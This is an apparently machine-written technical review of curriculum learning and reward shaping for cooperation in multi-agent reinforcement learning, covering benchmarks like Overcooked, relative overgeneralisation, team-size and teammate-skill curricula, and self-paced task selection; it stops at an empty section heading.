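# Curriculum learning and reward shaping for cooperation in multi-agent reinforcement learning

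## Why do agents that learn together often fail to cooperate?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents at once by trial and error in an environment that they all affect. An agent is anything that receives observations and picks actions, such as a game character, a warehouse robot or a language model with access to tools. In cooperative MARL, the agents form a team and share the result. These teams often learn poor joint behaviour, even when a good joint plan exists and each agent could carry out its part.

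Two common remedies are curricula and reward shaping. A curriculum is a sequence or changing mix of training tasks that leads from easier ones to the target task, the one the designer wants done. The easier tasks may differ from the target in layout, rules, rewards or number of agents. Reward shaping supplements the task reward, which defines success at the target task, with extra reward for steps that should lead to success. The agents train on the sum, called the shaped reward, but the designer still judges them by the task reward alone.

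### Two cooks in a kitchen

Much of the research on both remedies uses Overcooked, a simulated kitchen modelled on a video game. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes a grid with onion dispensers, plate dispensers, cooking pots, counters and delivery stations. The cooks carry items around the grid to make and deliver soup. How much they need each other depends on the layout. In Cramped Room, either cook can do every step, and the main difficulty is staying out of the other's way. In Forced Coordination, a counter divides the kitchen and the cooks have to work across it.

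*GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026) lists the rewards for the version of the cooking game in JaxMARL, a software library of multi-agent environments. The task reward is 20 points for each delivered dish, and it is a team reward, which every agent receives equally. The built-in shaping rewards go only to the cook who acts: 3 points for adding an ingredient to a pot, 3 for fetching a dish when the kitchen needs one, and 5 for lifting the finished soup out of the pot. These rewards don't guarantee that the behaviour with the highest shaped reward also earns the highest task reward. Potential-based shaping, in which the extra reward equals the discounted change in a score assigned to states, does guarantee this under certain conditions.

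Two other benchmarks come up often. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge and its faster reimplementation, SMAX, a team of units must destroy enemy units controlled by built-in rules. In Google Research Football, learned policies control players on one side of a simulated football match and try to score.

### The formal setting

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode (one run of the task), with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Urgun's kitchen runs use γ = 0.99 and episodes of up to 400 steps. A 20-point delivery adds about 7.3 to the return if it happens 100 steps after the first step, but only about 0.36 if it happens 400 steps after. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

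The standard model for several agents is the Markov game. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) defines it by a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, and a transition function. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the joint action (the actions of all the agents at that step). If all the reward functions are identical, the game is a team Markov game.

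Every agent in a Markov game observes the full state. A robot with a camera or a StarCraft unit with a limited sight range observes only part of it, so work on cooperation mostly uses the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. A Dec-POMDP has one reward function for the whole team, and it adds a set of possible observations for each agent and a function that gives the probability of each observation (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024, *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). Each agent's policy uses its own history of actions and observations, because a single observation may leave out something that mattered earlier.

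If the team is treated as a single agent that picks joint actions, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. With six actions each, two agents have 36 joint actions and ten agents have about 60 million. Every agent would also have to share its observations at every step. The usual compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use all available information, including the true state and every agent's actions. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations alone.

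Two algorithms of this kind are common in the literature. QMIX learns a value for each agent's actions and combines these into a team value that never falls when an agent's value rises. Each agent can then pick its own highest-valued action, and together these picks form the joint action with the highest estimated team value. MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) trains a policy, called the actor, for each agent. It does so using a central critic, a network that estimates the expected return from joint information and is used only during training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) uses the Dec-POMDP, centralised training, QMIX and MAPPO as concepts for analysing teams of language-model agents.

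### Sparse reward

A sparse reward is zero except at rare events, such as finishing the task. Until the first such event, the agents have nothing to learn from, because every policy they try returns zero. A single agent can take a long time to reach that event, and two agents can take far longer because both have to act correctly in the same episode.

Suppose a dish is delivered only if each cook makes four particular choices, and an untrained cook picks each time among five equally likely actions. One cook gets its half right with probability (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625. Both get their halves right in the same episode with probability (1/625)², or 1 in 390,625. Urgun's training runs last about five million steps, or roughly 12,500 episodes of 400 steps. In that many episodes, one cook would get its own half right about 20 times, while the pair would have about a 3 per cent chance of delivering even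 one dish. Real episodes allow more than one attempt, so the true odds are better, but the pair's chance of success on each attempt is still the product of the two cooks' individual chances.

The same arithmetic shows how much the two remedies can help. If the designer rewards each cook for its own half, each cook earns a reward about once in 625 episodes, whatever the other does. If one cook instead starts with a partner that already does its half correctly 50% of the time, the pair succeeds about once in 1,250 episodes.

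### Non-stationarity

Most single-agent algorithms assume that the environment is stationary, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same probability of each outcome. This assumption fails in a team because each agent's environment includes the other agents, which change as they learn. Wong and colleagues describe the result as a moving-target problem, in which an agent's best policy changes whenever the other agents' policies change.

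Suppose one cook in the divided kitchen has learned to put onions on the counter because its partner carries them to the pot. The partner, still exploring, starts to wait by the plates instead. Putting onions on the counter now leads to no reward, so the first cook lowers its estimate of that action's value and stops doing it. When the partner tries the pot again, there are no onions, so it lowers its estimate of the value of going there too. Neither cook made an error, given what the other was doing at the time.

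Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, examined whether Q-learning still converges when several agents learn at once. A Q-learner keeps an estimated value for each action and moves the estimate a little towards the reward after every try. With a single learner, the estimates converge to the true values, provided that the steps shrink suitably and the learner keeps trying every action. With several learners, this guarantee no longer holds. Claus and Boutilier nevertheless argue that, in repeated games with a common reward, the probability that the learners reach a Nash equilibrium approaches one if their exploration also fades over time. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own policy.

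So in this simple setting, non-stationarity slows learning but doesn't stop it from converging. Claus and Boutilier doubt that this guarantee is of much practical use in complicated games, because agents explore less over time and each change in behaviour therefore takes longer than the last. The guarantee also doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach, and a game can have several that differ greatly in value.

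### Credit assignment

Credit assignment means working out which agent's action, at which moment, caused the reward. This is hard even with a lone cook, because when soup goes out at step 180, any earlier move may have been the one that mattered. A team reward also makes it hard to tell which agent earned it. Both cooks receive 20 points for a delivery, even if one has spent the whole episode walking into a wall, and the algorithm then makes that cook more likely to walk into walls. If this continues, that cook can become a lazy agent, one that contributes little because its teammates earn the team reward without it. Conversely, a cook that fills the pot faultlessly gets nothing if its partner never brings a plate.

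Over many episodes, an agent can learn which actions are useful because rewards follow them more often than they follow useless ones. But its teammates' behaviour adds noise to every sample, and larger teams add more. A central critic is not a simple fix. Lyu and colleagues prove that, when the critics are accurate, a central critic gives each agent's policy updates a higher variance than a separate critic for each agent does. A separate critic averages over what the teammates might do, whereas the central critic's estimate varies with what they actually did. Overcooked's built-in shaping avoids part of the problem by rewarding only the cook who acted. Difference rewards do something similar for the task reward by comparing the team's score with the score it would have had without one agent's contribution.

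### Relative overgeneralisation

Agents can also fail to cooperate in a game with no hidden information, a reward after every move and only nine possible outcomes. The standard example is Claus and Boutilier's climbing game, in which two agents each choose A, B or C at the same time and both receive the payoff in the corresponding cell. The table below uses Lyu and colleagues' arrangement of the payoffs and adds each action's average payoff against a partner who chooses at random.

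| | Agent 1 plays A | Agent 1 plays B | Agent 1 plays C | Average for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2 plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| **Agent 2 plays B** | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| **Agent 2 plays C** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |
| **Average for agent 1** | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 | |

The best outcome is 11, when both agents play A. Early in training, though, each agent's partner chooses roughly at random, and A then loses 6.33 on average. C is the only action with a positive average for either agent, so both move to C and collect 5. While agent 1 stays on C, agent 2 does better by switching to B (6 instead of 5). Once agent 2 plays B, agent 1 does better with B as well (7 instead of 6). Both agents then stay at 7, as Claus and Boutilier's learners did after following this path.

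Both agents playing B is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both playing A. An agent benefits from switching from B to A only if its partner already plays A often enough. If the partner plays A with probability p and B otherwise, the agent's expected payoff is 11p − 30(1 − p) for A and −30p + 7(1 − p) for B, so A is better only when p exceeds about 0.47. A partner that plays B but picks an action at random one time in ten plays A about 3 per cent of the time.

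Agents that learn together can settle on a mediocre joint action because it does tolerably well whatever the partner does, while the best one does badly if the partner errs. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, call this problem relative overgeneralisation. The stag hunt, a classic game about trust between hunters, has the same tension. Large penalties make the problem worse, but it can occur without them. Wei and Luke give a game in which the best joint action earns a reward of 10, any mismatch with it earns 0, and the remaining four outcomes earn 5, 6, 6 and 7. Averaged over the partner's possible actions, the reward is still highest for the action that can lead to 7.

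Lyu and colleagues prove that centralised training does not fix this when each agent has its own policy, even though a central critic can learn that joint action A, A is worth 11. An agent can change only its own action probabilities, so its policy update has to average the critic's values over whatever its partner currently does. A separate critic for each agent does this averaging while it learns its values, whereas with a central critic it happens at the policy update, and the expected update is the same either way. The proof assumes that the critics have converged to the correct values. Real critics have not, but their errors give little reason to expect more cooperation.

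QMIX falls into the same trap for a different reason. *CURO* (Shi, Liu and Peng, 2022) tested it on a task in which eight predators hunt eight prey on a grid. Two predators that attempt a catch together earn a reward of 10, but if one attempts it alone, the team loses 2. An attempt therefore has a positive expected reward only if the partner joins in more than one time in six, and an untrained partner rarely joins that often. Each predator's best choice also depends on the other's, which QMIX cannot represent because of its constraint on how the agents' values are combined. QMIX never reached a positive return. A variant called WQMIX, which gives more weight to the better joint actions, solved this version but failed when each catch needed three predators. Shi and colleagues found the same problem in methods that adjust policies directly.

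Changing the learner itself can help. Wei and Luke contrast learners that judge an action by its average reward with learners that judge it by the highest reward it has ever brought. The second kind finds A in the climbing game, because it needs to receive the reward of 11 only once. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) applies a related idea to MAPPO and reaches the optimum where ordinary MAPPO stays at a local optimum. Such optimism can mislead learners when rewards are partly random, because the highest reward on record may be a fluke. Wei and Luke observed that no existing algorithm completely solved a version of the climbing game with fully random rewards. Their own method starts out optimistic and shifts towards averages as training goes on. The game is still used as a test, most recently in *QSIM* (2026).

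Designers can also change the task. Claus and Boutilier's second example, the penalty game, has two joint actions that give a reward of 10, a safe one that gives 2, and a penalty k for a particular kind of mismatch. Against a random partner, an action that can lead to 10 averages (10 + k)/3 and the safe action averages 2/3, so the first has the higher average when k is greater than −8. In 100 runs at each setting, Claus and Boutilier's learners reached a reward of 10 less often as the penalty grew. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) sets k to 0, −25, −50, −75 and −100, so learners that go by averages initially favor the safe action in every setting except the first. A designer who can reduce the penalty early in training can keep agents from favoring the safe action while they learn the value of the better ones.

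## What does a curriculum for a team make easier?

A curriculum makes the first rewards easier to reach, but it helps on the target task only if the behaviour that earned those rewards still works there. Claus and Boutilier's small penalty game illustrates both points. With the penalty at −100, agents learning from scratch learn to avoid the risky actions that can earn 10. If the designer sets the penalty to zero until both agents have settled on a joint action worth 10, and then restores it, each agent has a partner that nearly always plays the matching action. Even if that partner still picks at random one time in ten, the risky action averages about 6. The safe action, which earns 2 only when both agents choose it, averages less than 0.1, so the agents keep choosing the risky one.

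This works because the solution of the easy game is also a Nash equilibrium of the hard one. In a kitchen or a traffic simulator, the designer usually can't check whether that is true without training the agents. Hand-designed curricula for teams mostly vary the number of agents, whether an agent first trains alone, how skilled its partners are, or the physics of the task. In other curricula, an algorithm picks the next task, or the designer changes the reward or the number of agents that a task requires.

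### Number of agents

*Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Long, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduces EPC, a method that starts with a few agents and doubles the team until it reaches the desired size. EPC runs on top of MADDPG, an algorithm that gives each agent its own policy and central critic.

The first obstacle is the network. An ordinary critic for three agents has input slots for three observations and three actions. With six agents there is nowhere to put the rest, so the designer would have to build a new network and throw away the trained one. Long and colleagues get round this with attention. A single encoder f turns each teammate's observation and action into a vector. The network scores how relevant each vector is to the agent's own situation, converts the scores into weights α that sum to one, and adds up the weighted vectors:

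vᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ f(oⱼ, aⱼ), summed over all agents j other than i.

The result has the same length whether there are two teammates or 23, so the later layers don't need to change. The policy network uses the same method, because each observation also contains a varying number of agents and objects.

Training then goes as follows:

1. Train K separate teams at the smallest size.
2. Merge each team with every team, including itself, which gives K(K + 1)/2 candidate teams of twice the size. A team merged with itself consists of pairs of clones.
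3. Retrain every candidate at the new size.
4. Keep the K candidates with the highest average reward and return to step 2, until the team is large enough.

If the game has two roles, such as wolves and sheep, the designer merges agents within each role, then pairs each candidate in one role with each in the other to form games. With K = 2, each role has three candidates, so there are nine games to train. Training them in parallel adds little time but takes more computation.

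Step 4 addresses a weakness of plain cloning. Each stage trains agents for the current team size, and those that do best at that size may adapt poorly to a larger team. Long and colleagues also ran a simpler curriculum, which clones one team and retrains it, to measure how much selection adds.

Their fully cooperative test, Food Collection, has as many food locations as agents. The team earns a reward for each occupied location and a penalty for each collision. The curriculum started with 3 agents and grew to 6, 12 and then 24, while the baselines trained from scratch for the same total number of episodes. The table shows the team reward.

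| | 3 agents | 6 agents | 12 agents | 24 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG, original network | 55.1 | 17.0 | 6.3 | 10.3 |
| MADDPG, attention network | 61.6 | 49.4 | 49.5 | 33.4 |
| Cloning curriculum | 61.6 | 58.0 | 52.4 | 50.0 |
| EPC | 64.8 | 63.7 | 59.5 | 59.5 |

With 24 agents, the attention network alone accounts for almost half of EPC's lead over the original MADDPG. Cloning adds another 17 points and selection adds 9. But selection made little difference to how much of the food the team covered. Agents occupied 27% of the food locations without a curriculum, 56% with cloning and 57% with EPC.

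Long and colleagues also tested two games with opponents. In a battle between teams of 16, they measured each method's reward against a team trained with EPC. EPC earned 190, the cloning curriculum 109 and the attention network without a curriculum 29. In a game with 24 sheep and 16 wolves, they report that EPC's sheep earned ten times the reward of the best sheep trained without a curriculum. That ratio holds only after the rewards are rescaled so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1. The raw rewards were −44 for EPC's sheep and −111 for the others, which is a clear improvement but still negative.

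In *From Few to More*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on StarCraft II battles that grew from 5 units a side to 10 and then 15. They expected the skills to carry over because each unit sees only its surroundings and deals with a few neighbours at a time, so much of a large battle looks like a small one to it. They compared three ways of using the earlier training: replaying stored experience from the smaller battles, penalising the new policy for departing from the old ones, and continuing training from the old network's weights. Reusing the weights worked best, but it required a network that accepts any number of units. They built one by encoding each visible unit separately and then taking the sum, mean or maximum of the results.

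Independent Q-learners, which each learn from their own observations without a central critic, never won the 15-a-side battle when Wang and colleagues trained them from scratch for 7.5 million steps, as many as the whole curriculum used. In a second simulator, the curriculum started with battles of 10 a side and worked up to 50. With the curriculum and the maximum-based network, the Q-learners killed all 50 enemies and kept about 20 of their own units. Without the curriculum, they killed 32 and kept fewer than one on average. The benefit depended heavily on the learning algorithm. For ACER, which reuses stored experience to adjust its policy, the curriculum raised kills from about 4 to 9, but no units survived either way. Wang and colleagues set the stages by hand and found that their choices were critical, including how long to train on each stage and which saved network to load.

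Both methods retrain the whole team each time it grows, so every agent still has to adapt to changing partners. Aina and Ha (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, instead train only the newly added agent. Their simulated robots fetch pellets through a narrow tunnel, where they easily block one another. Two robots first learn together. Each additional robot then learns from scratch while the earlier robots' policies stay fixed, so the new robot trains in a stationary environment, without the moving-target problem.

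Aina and Ha's complete system delivered 87 pellets per episode with two robots, 115 with four and 110 with eight. MAPPO delivered 99, 57 and 2, and MADDPG 33, 28 and 1. So MAPPO, the newer algorithm, did not remove the scaling problem that Long and colleagues had worked on in 2020. These numbers don't isolate the effect of the curriculum, because Aina and Ha's robots also leave virtual pheromones, which show other robots where there has been recent activity, and the baselines had no pheromones. With pheromones but no curriculum, the robots coordinated well in teams of three and four but could still jam in a team of five, a problem that adding the curriculum fixed.

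The totals also stop rising after four robots. The larger teams learned to leave some robots idle, which is sensible in a crowded tunnel but would be a failure in a task that needs every robot. The robots shared the work less equally with the curriculum than with pheromones alone. Freezing may contribute to this, since the earlier robots can't change their behavior to make room for a newcomer, which has to adapt to them.

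### Individual skill before teamwork

Even in a small team, an agent has to learn its own job and how to cooperate at the same time. *CM3* (Yang, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2018) separates the two. It studies tasks in which each agent has its own goal, such as a lane to reach, and the team does best when every agent succeeds.

In the first stage, the designer removes all agents but one from the simulator, along with the parts of the observations and rewards that depend on the others. The remaining agent learns to reach randomly chosen goals. Its policy network and critic have no inputs for other agents yet, so they are smaller and take less compute to train.

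In the second stage, the other agents return, and each agent starts with a copy of the trained policy. Yang and colleagues add a module that processes what the agent observes about the others, and they feed its output into a hidden layer of the old network. The agent can therefore already pursue its goal when this stage begins, and further training adjusts both the old network and the new module. They extend two copies of the critic in the same way. One learns to evaluate joint actions, and the other learns to estimate how one agent's action affects another agent's progress toward its goal, which helps with credit assignment.

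A small example shows why this could help exploration. Two agents stand at opposite ends of a row in a grid that is three rows high, and each has to reach the other's starting place. A policy learned alone takes each agent straight ahead, which brings them to where they need to cooperate but then makes them collide. If they mostly go straight but sometimes move at random, they may both happen to step aside and then carry on to their goals. By Yang and colleagues' formula, agents that follow the solo policy half the time and act randomly otherwise complete an optimal swap about 380 times as often as agents that always act randomly, while agents that always follow the solo policy never complete one.

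Yang and colleagues tested CM3 on three navigation tasks, a double lane merge in the traffic simulator SUMO, and a game called Checkers. In Checkers, one agent gains reward from red squares and loses it from yellow ones, and the rewards are reversed for the other agent, so each has to clear a path for its partner. They compared CM3 with QMIX, independent actor-critic learners, and COMA, which uses a central critic to compare an agent's action with its alternatives.

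- In navigation, CM3 converged more than 15,000 episodes before the independent learners, after only 1,000 episodes of solo training. The independent learners reached the same final performance, while QMIX and COMA settled for less.
- In the lane merge, CM3 and QMIX performed equally well within the margin of error. The other two methods learned to drive straight on without merging.
- In Checkers, CM3 reached the best possible result 10,000 episodes before QMIX and COMA, after 5,000 episodes of solo training.

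So CM3's gain was often in speed rather than in the final result. Some of that gain comes from how CM3 assigns credit, but the curriculum matters too. When Yang and colleagues trained the full second-stage network without the solo stage, it did much worse in every environment. Each comparison is based on three training runs.

They also tested cars in heavy traffic after training them in pairs on an empty road. Performance hardly dropped, even for combinations of starting and target lanes that had been rare in training. The surrounding cars followed the simulator's own rules and interacted little with the trained pair, so this is a mild test of whether the policies cope with more agents.

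A solo stage also needs a task that one agent can do alone. In the divided kitchen of Forced Coordination, a lone cook can't deliver anything, so solo training on the task reward would teach it nothing.

### Skill of the teammates

A partner that already knows the task can help a learner reach its first reward much sooner, as the two-cook calculation showed. Bhati, Gottipati and colleagues tested how skilled this partner should be and whether its skill should rise or fall during training (*Curriculum Learning for Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

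Bhati and colleagues first trained a pair of Overcooked agents together and saved copies of one agent after 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 episodes. The frozen copies served as the low-, medium- and high-skilled partners. A new learner then trained for 10,000 episodes, either with one partner throughout or with each of the three for a third of the time, in rising or falling order of skill. The learner trained on the team reward, but they also recorded how much each agent earned individually. They repeated each condition with five random seeds.

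The team earned more at first with the rising order, but the falling order overtook it in the last third and finished with the higher team reward. The learner's own reward was higher early on with the falling order, then dropped in the last third, when the learner was paired with the low-skilled partner. Both orders gave a higher team reward than training with another beginner.

The results with a single partner help explain this pattern. The low-skilled partner produced the highest team reward fastest, but the learner earned almost nothing and became a lazy agent. The medium-skilled partner led to one of the highest team rewards and the highest reward for the learner. Bhati and colleagues rate this partner above both curricula, so their experiment gives little support for changing partners on a schedule.

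Oddly, the least trained partner earned the most for the team, which suggests that training time is a poor measure of skill here. The later copies may have adapted to the agent they were trained with, making them less useful to a new one. The comparison of the two orders is also flawed because it uses rewards earned during training, when the rising order ends with the 10,000-episode partner and the falling order with the 2,000-episode one. The difference at the end may come from the partner rather than from what the learner learned. Pairing all the learners with the same unfamiliar partner after training would separate the two effects.

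### Physical difficulty

Robot simulators let a designer change the physics as well. *Co-jump* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this to train two four-legged robots to jump together. A small robot, the jumper, lies on the back of a larger one, the launcher. The launcher throws the jumper upwards, and the jumper has to push off at the right moment to land on a platform that neither could reach alone. Each robot's policy uses its own body sensors, a command, and the platform's position and size. The policies exchange no messages and are trained with MAPPO.

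The curriculum has four stages:

1. **Gravity.** Training starts at 7.0 m/s² and rises in steps to the normal 9.81, so that early, clumsy jumps sometimes reach the platform.
2. **Target.** The platform is at first 0.8 m high and straight ahead. After every 25,000 successful jumps, the range of directions widens by 15°, up to 90°. The maximum height then rises to 1.0 m.
3. **Starting position.** The jumper first starts upright in the air above the launcher, which gives it a moment to adjust its posture. Over 15 steps, the starting point moves down until the jumper lies flat on the launcher's back.
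4. **Delay.** The robots have to stay still before jumping, for up to 1.6 seconds by the end. Placing one robot on another in the simulator causes vibrations that real robots don't have at that point, and the wait lets them die down.

The whole procedure took about two and a half hours on one graphics card. In simulation, the robots succeeded in 92% of attempts at a 0.9 m platform and 93% at 1.2 m. Dong and colleagues also ran two existing single-robot controllers on both robots, without joint training. One of them, OmniNet, succeeded in 98% of attempts at 0.9 m, although its jumper often fell off after landing. At 1.2 m, it succeeded in only 0.2%. The other controller almost never succeeded at either height. These comparisons show that the robots need to train together, but they provide little evidence about the curriculum.

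The evidence for the curriculum comes from removing parts of it. At a height of 0.8 m, training with the full curriculum gave a 97.7% success rate, and removing either the gravity stage or the starting-position stage reduced success to zero. Without the gravity stage, the jumper still rose to 1.06 m, compared with 1.14 m under the full curriculum, but landed an average of 0.82 m from the target. It had learned to jump high but hadn't reached the platform often enough to learn where to land. Without the starting-position stage, the jumper leapt as soon as the episode began, which earned some of the shaped reward for jumping but ruined the joint launch. The ablations don't cover the target and delay stages.

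For the physical robots, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned the policies in two further steps, first switching to a different model of robot for the jumper and then doing the same for the launcher. The final pair, a 15 kg jumper and a 90 kg launcher, jumped onto platforms of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 m, both forwards and sideways. The jumper's feet rose 1.1 m, compared with 0.45 m for a robot jumping alone. The 1.1 m is presumably measured from the launcher's back, since the highest platform was taller than that. The policies didn't communicate, but the robots' timing was coordinated by a single workstation that computed both robots' actions and sent them at the same time.

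### Carrying skills over without retraining

In the successful cases above, agents kept training after the task became harder, so the final results don't show how much of the earlier behaviour was right and how much the agents had to unlearn. Long and colleagues did double their largest teams by cloning agents, without retraining them. EPC's agents scored higher than the others, but the scores are again rescaled between the worst and best method, so they don't show how much performance each method lost.

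*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer measurement by comparing racing drones trained alone with drones trained among others. The drones compete rather than work as a team, but they all do badly if they crash. Drones trained alone flew the fastest laps in simulation, at 4.93 seconds. When four copies of such a policy raced each other, they had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate, because they all chose the same line and couldn't observe their rivals. CM3's second stage has to add both things these drones lack, the ability to observe others and the training to respond to them.

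Training together did not guarantee that the skill would carry over to new partners either. Four drones that had trained together almost never collided with each other, because they had learned racing lines that fitted together. When Geles and colleagues raced each of these policies against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average before crashing. A curriculum that clones agents creates the same situation, since each clone meets a partner that behaves exactly as it does, unlike the teammates it trained with. Long and colleagues retrain the clones, which gives them a chance to become different again.

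Training against more varied opponents helped. Geles and colleagues also trained drones against a pool containing past versions of themselves and policies trained in other ways. These drones completed about 90% of the race against three copies of themselves, and on average they were only 0.03 seconds per lap slower than the drones trained alone. But they had never raced in groups larger than four, and with eight drones on the track they completed 56% of the race.

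## Can the training process choose the next task itself?

In the curricula described so far, a person mostly set the stages in advance. In an automatic curriculum, a program measures how the agents are doing and picks their next task. Researchers call the program the teacher and the agents the student.

Finding the best possible curriculum isn't practical. It can take more computation than learning the target task from scratch, according to a result by Narvekar and Stone cited in *Self-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues, 2020). Teachers therefore choose tasks using a signal that is easy to compute, such as the return, the critic's errors or the win rate. A poor signal can keep the agents on tasks from which they learn little.

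### Expected return

Self-paced learning began in supervised learning, where a model trains on labelled examples. *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Self-Paced Learning with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how the algorithm gives each example a weight and adjusts the weights during training. In the simplest version, the model trains only on examples where its current error is below a threshold. Raising the threshold adds harder examples.

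Self-paced reinforcement learning (SPRL) does the same with tasks. A vector c, the context, describes each task. It might contain the width of a gate or the number of agents. The teacher keeps a probability distribution over contexts, p(c|ν), and changes it by adjusting the parameters ν, usually the mean and spread of a bell curve. A second distribution, μ(c), describes the tasks that the designer cares about. If there is only one target task, μ puts practically all its weight on that task. Zhao, Li and Pajarinen (2022), in *Learning Progress Driven Multi-Agent Curriculum*, write the teacher's problem as:

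minimise over ν: D_KL(p(c|ν) ‖ μ(c))

subject to: E[J(θ, c)] ≥ V_LB, with c drawn from p(c|ν), and D_KL(p(c|ν) ‖ p(c|ν′)) ≤ ε

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. J(θ, c) is the current policy's expected return on task c, where θ are the policy's parameters. V_LB is a return threshold that the designer sets, and ν′ are the task distribution's parameters before the update. The teacher moves the task distribution as close to the target as it can while keeping the agents' average return above the threshold and changing the distribution only a little at each step.

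At the start, the agents usually can't reach the return threshold, V_LB, on any mix of tasks, so the teacher moves towards tasks with higher returns, regardless of the target. Once the average return passes V_LB, the teacher starts moving towards the target, and it pauses whenever the return falls below V_LB again. It compares distributions using the episodes it already has, weighting each one by how much more or less likely its task would be under the new distribution.

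The limit ε determines how fast the curriculum can move. For two bell curves with the same spread σ, the divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². With a spread of 2 agents and ε = 0.05, the average team size can change by at most about 0.6 agents per update.

Klink and colleagues' 2020 version uses a penalty instead of a threshold. It maximises the expected return minus α times the divergence from the target, and sets α each round so that the penalty is a fixed proportion of the average reward. They tested it with a single agent that steers a point through a gate in a wall. The context consists of the gate's width, its position and the friction of the ground, and the target is a narrow gate at a particular position on frictionless ground. The teacher first chose wide gates in many positions, then narrowed them and moved them to the target position.

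With the learning algorithm PPO, the average final reward over 20 runs was 9.35, compared with 2.34 for ALP-GMM, a teacher that favours tasks on which the return has recently changed a lot. ALP-GMM has no target distribution, so it can spend much of training on tasks far from the one the agent is meant to learn.

### Learning progress

Zhao and colleagues use SPRL to set the number of agents in a team. All the agents share one policy, so a new agent can use what the others have learned. Unlike the curricula that clone agents, their curriculum can make the team smaller as well as larger.

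In Simple-Spread, a two-dimensional task, agents have to cover a set of landmarks. Adding agents makes the task easier if the number of landmarks stays the same. Zhao and colleagues use eight landmarks and reward the team only when it covers at least four, so a curriculum that starts with few agents starts when the team is least likely to earn any reward.

Zhao and colleagues see two problems with using the return to choose the next task here. With a very large team, even random movement covers every landmark, so the return is already at its maximum and the agents have nothing to learn. A larger team also makes credit assignment harder. In the 2025 conference version, they keep the second objection but replace the first with the argument that the return is a noisy measure of difficulty because it varies a lot from episode to episode.

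Their alternative, self-paced MARL (SPMARL), follows the critic's error instead:

LP(c) = ½ E[(R − V(s))²]

R is the discounted return that the team received from state s onwards, and V(s) is the critic's prediction. Zhao and colleagues call this quantity learning progress. They reason that the critic predicts the returns of the current policy, so its predictions settle once the policy stops changing. A large error then indicates a task on which the agents are still learning. SPMARL uses this signal only until the average return reaches V_LB, then moves towards the target exactly as SPRL does.

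The two signals can pick different tasks. Suppose a team receives a reward of 1 if it covers all eight landmarks by the end of an episode and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The teacher can choose 8, 12 or 20 agents, and has so far chosen each equally often. If the team succeeds with probability p and the critic always predicts p, learning progress is ½p(1 − p).

| | 8 agents (target) | 12 agents | 20 agents |
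|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Learning progress | 0.0098 | 0.125 | 0.0098 |

The average return is 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.6 the teacher isn't yet moving towards the target. A teacher that follows return shifts towards 20 agents, where the team already succeeds almost always, while one that follows learning progress shifts towards 12 agents, where success and failure are equally common and the agents can compare what led to each.

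But this result depends on an accurate critic. Early in training, the critic may predict zero everywhere because the agents have rarely received a reward. The learning progress is then p/2, and the teacher picks 20 agents, just as it would if it used return. Critic error can also reflect chance rather than learning. If a fair coin decided the outcome of every episode, the learning progress would stay at 0.125 however long the agents trained.

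Zhao and colleagues ran Simple-Spread with a target of eight agents and five random seeds. MAPPO learned nothing useful without a curriculum or with one that steadily increased the number of agents. SPRL and SPMARL both reached good performance, and SPMARL did so sooner. SPMARL also moved to larger teams faster than SPRL did, before coming back down to eight. If its advantage came from avoiding large teams where there was little to learn, it should have moved to them more slowly. Zhao and colleagues attribute SPMARL's speed to a better signal, since the critic gives an error at every step while an episode gives only one return. This explanation fits the noise objection in the 2025 version better than either of the original two objections.

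The second test, the XOR game, gives each of ten players ten possible actions and rewards the team only if all ten choose differently. This game is easier for smaller teams. Players choosing at random succeed about once in 2,756 attempts, compared with once in two when there are two players and two actions. MAPPO failed on its own, training with a steadily growing team eventually found the solution, and the two self-paced methods found it faster.

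The third test was a five-against-five battle in SMACv2, a version of the StarCraft challenge with more randomness. The team received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no other reward. MAPPO again learned nothing useful without a curriculum. SPRL and SPMARL finished with similar win rates, but SPMARL got there sooner. It also did better than a curriculum that started with 15 agents and reduced the number at a steady rate.

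In these tests, learning progress sped up training but didn't lead to a better final team than return did. The project page for the 2025 version adds four more SMACv2 battles, and Zhao and colleagues report that SPMARL matched or beat every baseline in them. They also found that SPMARL worked across a broad range of thresholds.

### Success at the edge of the solved tasks

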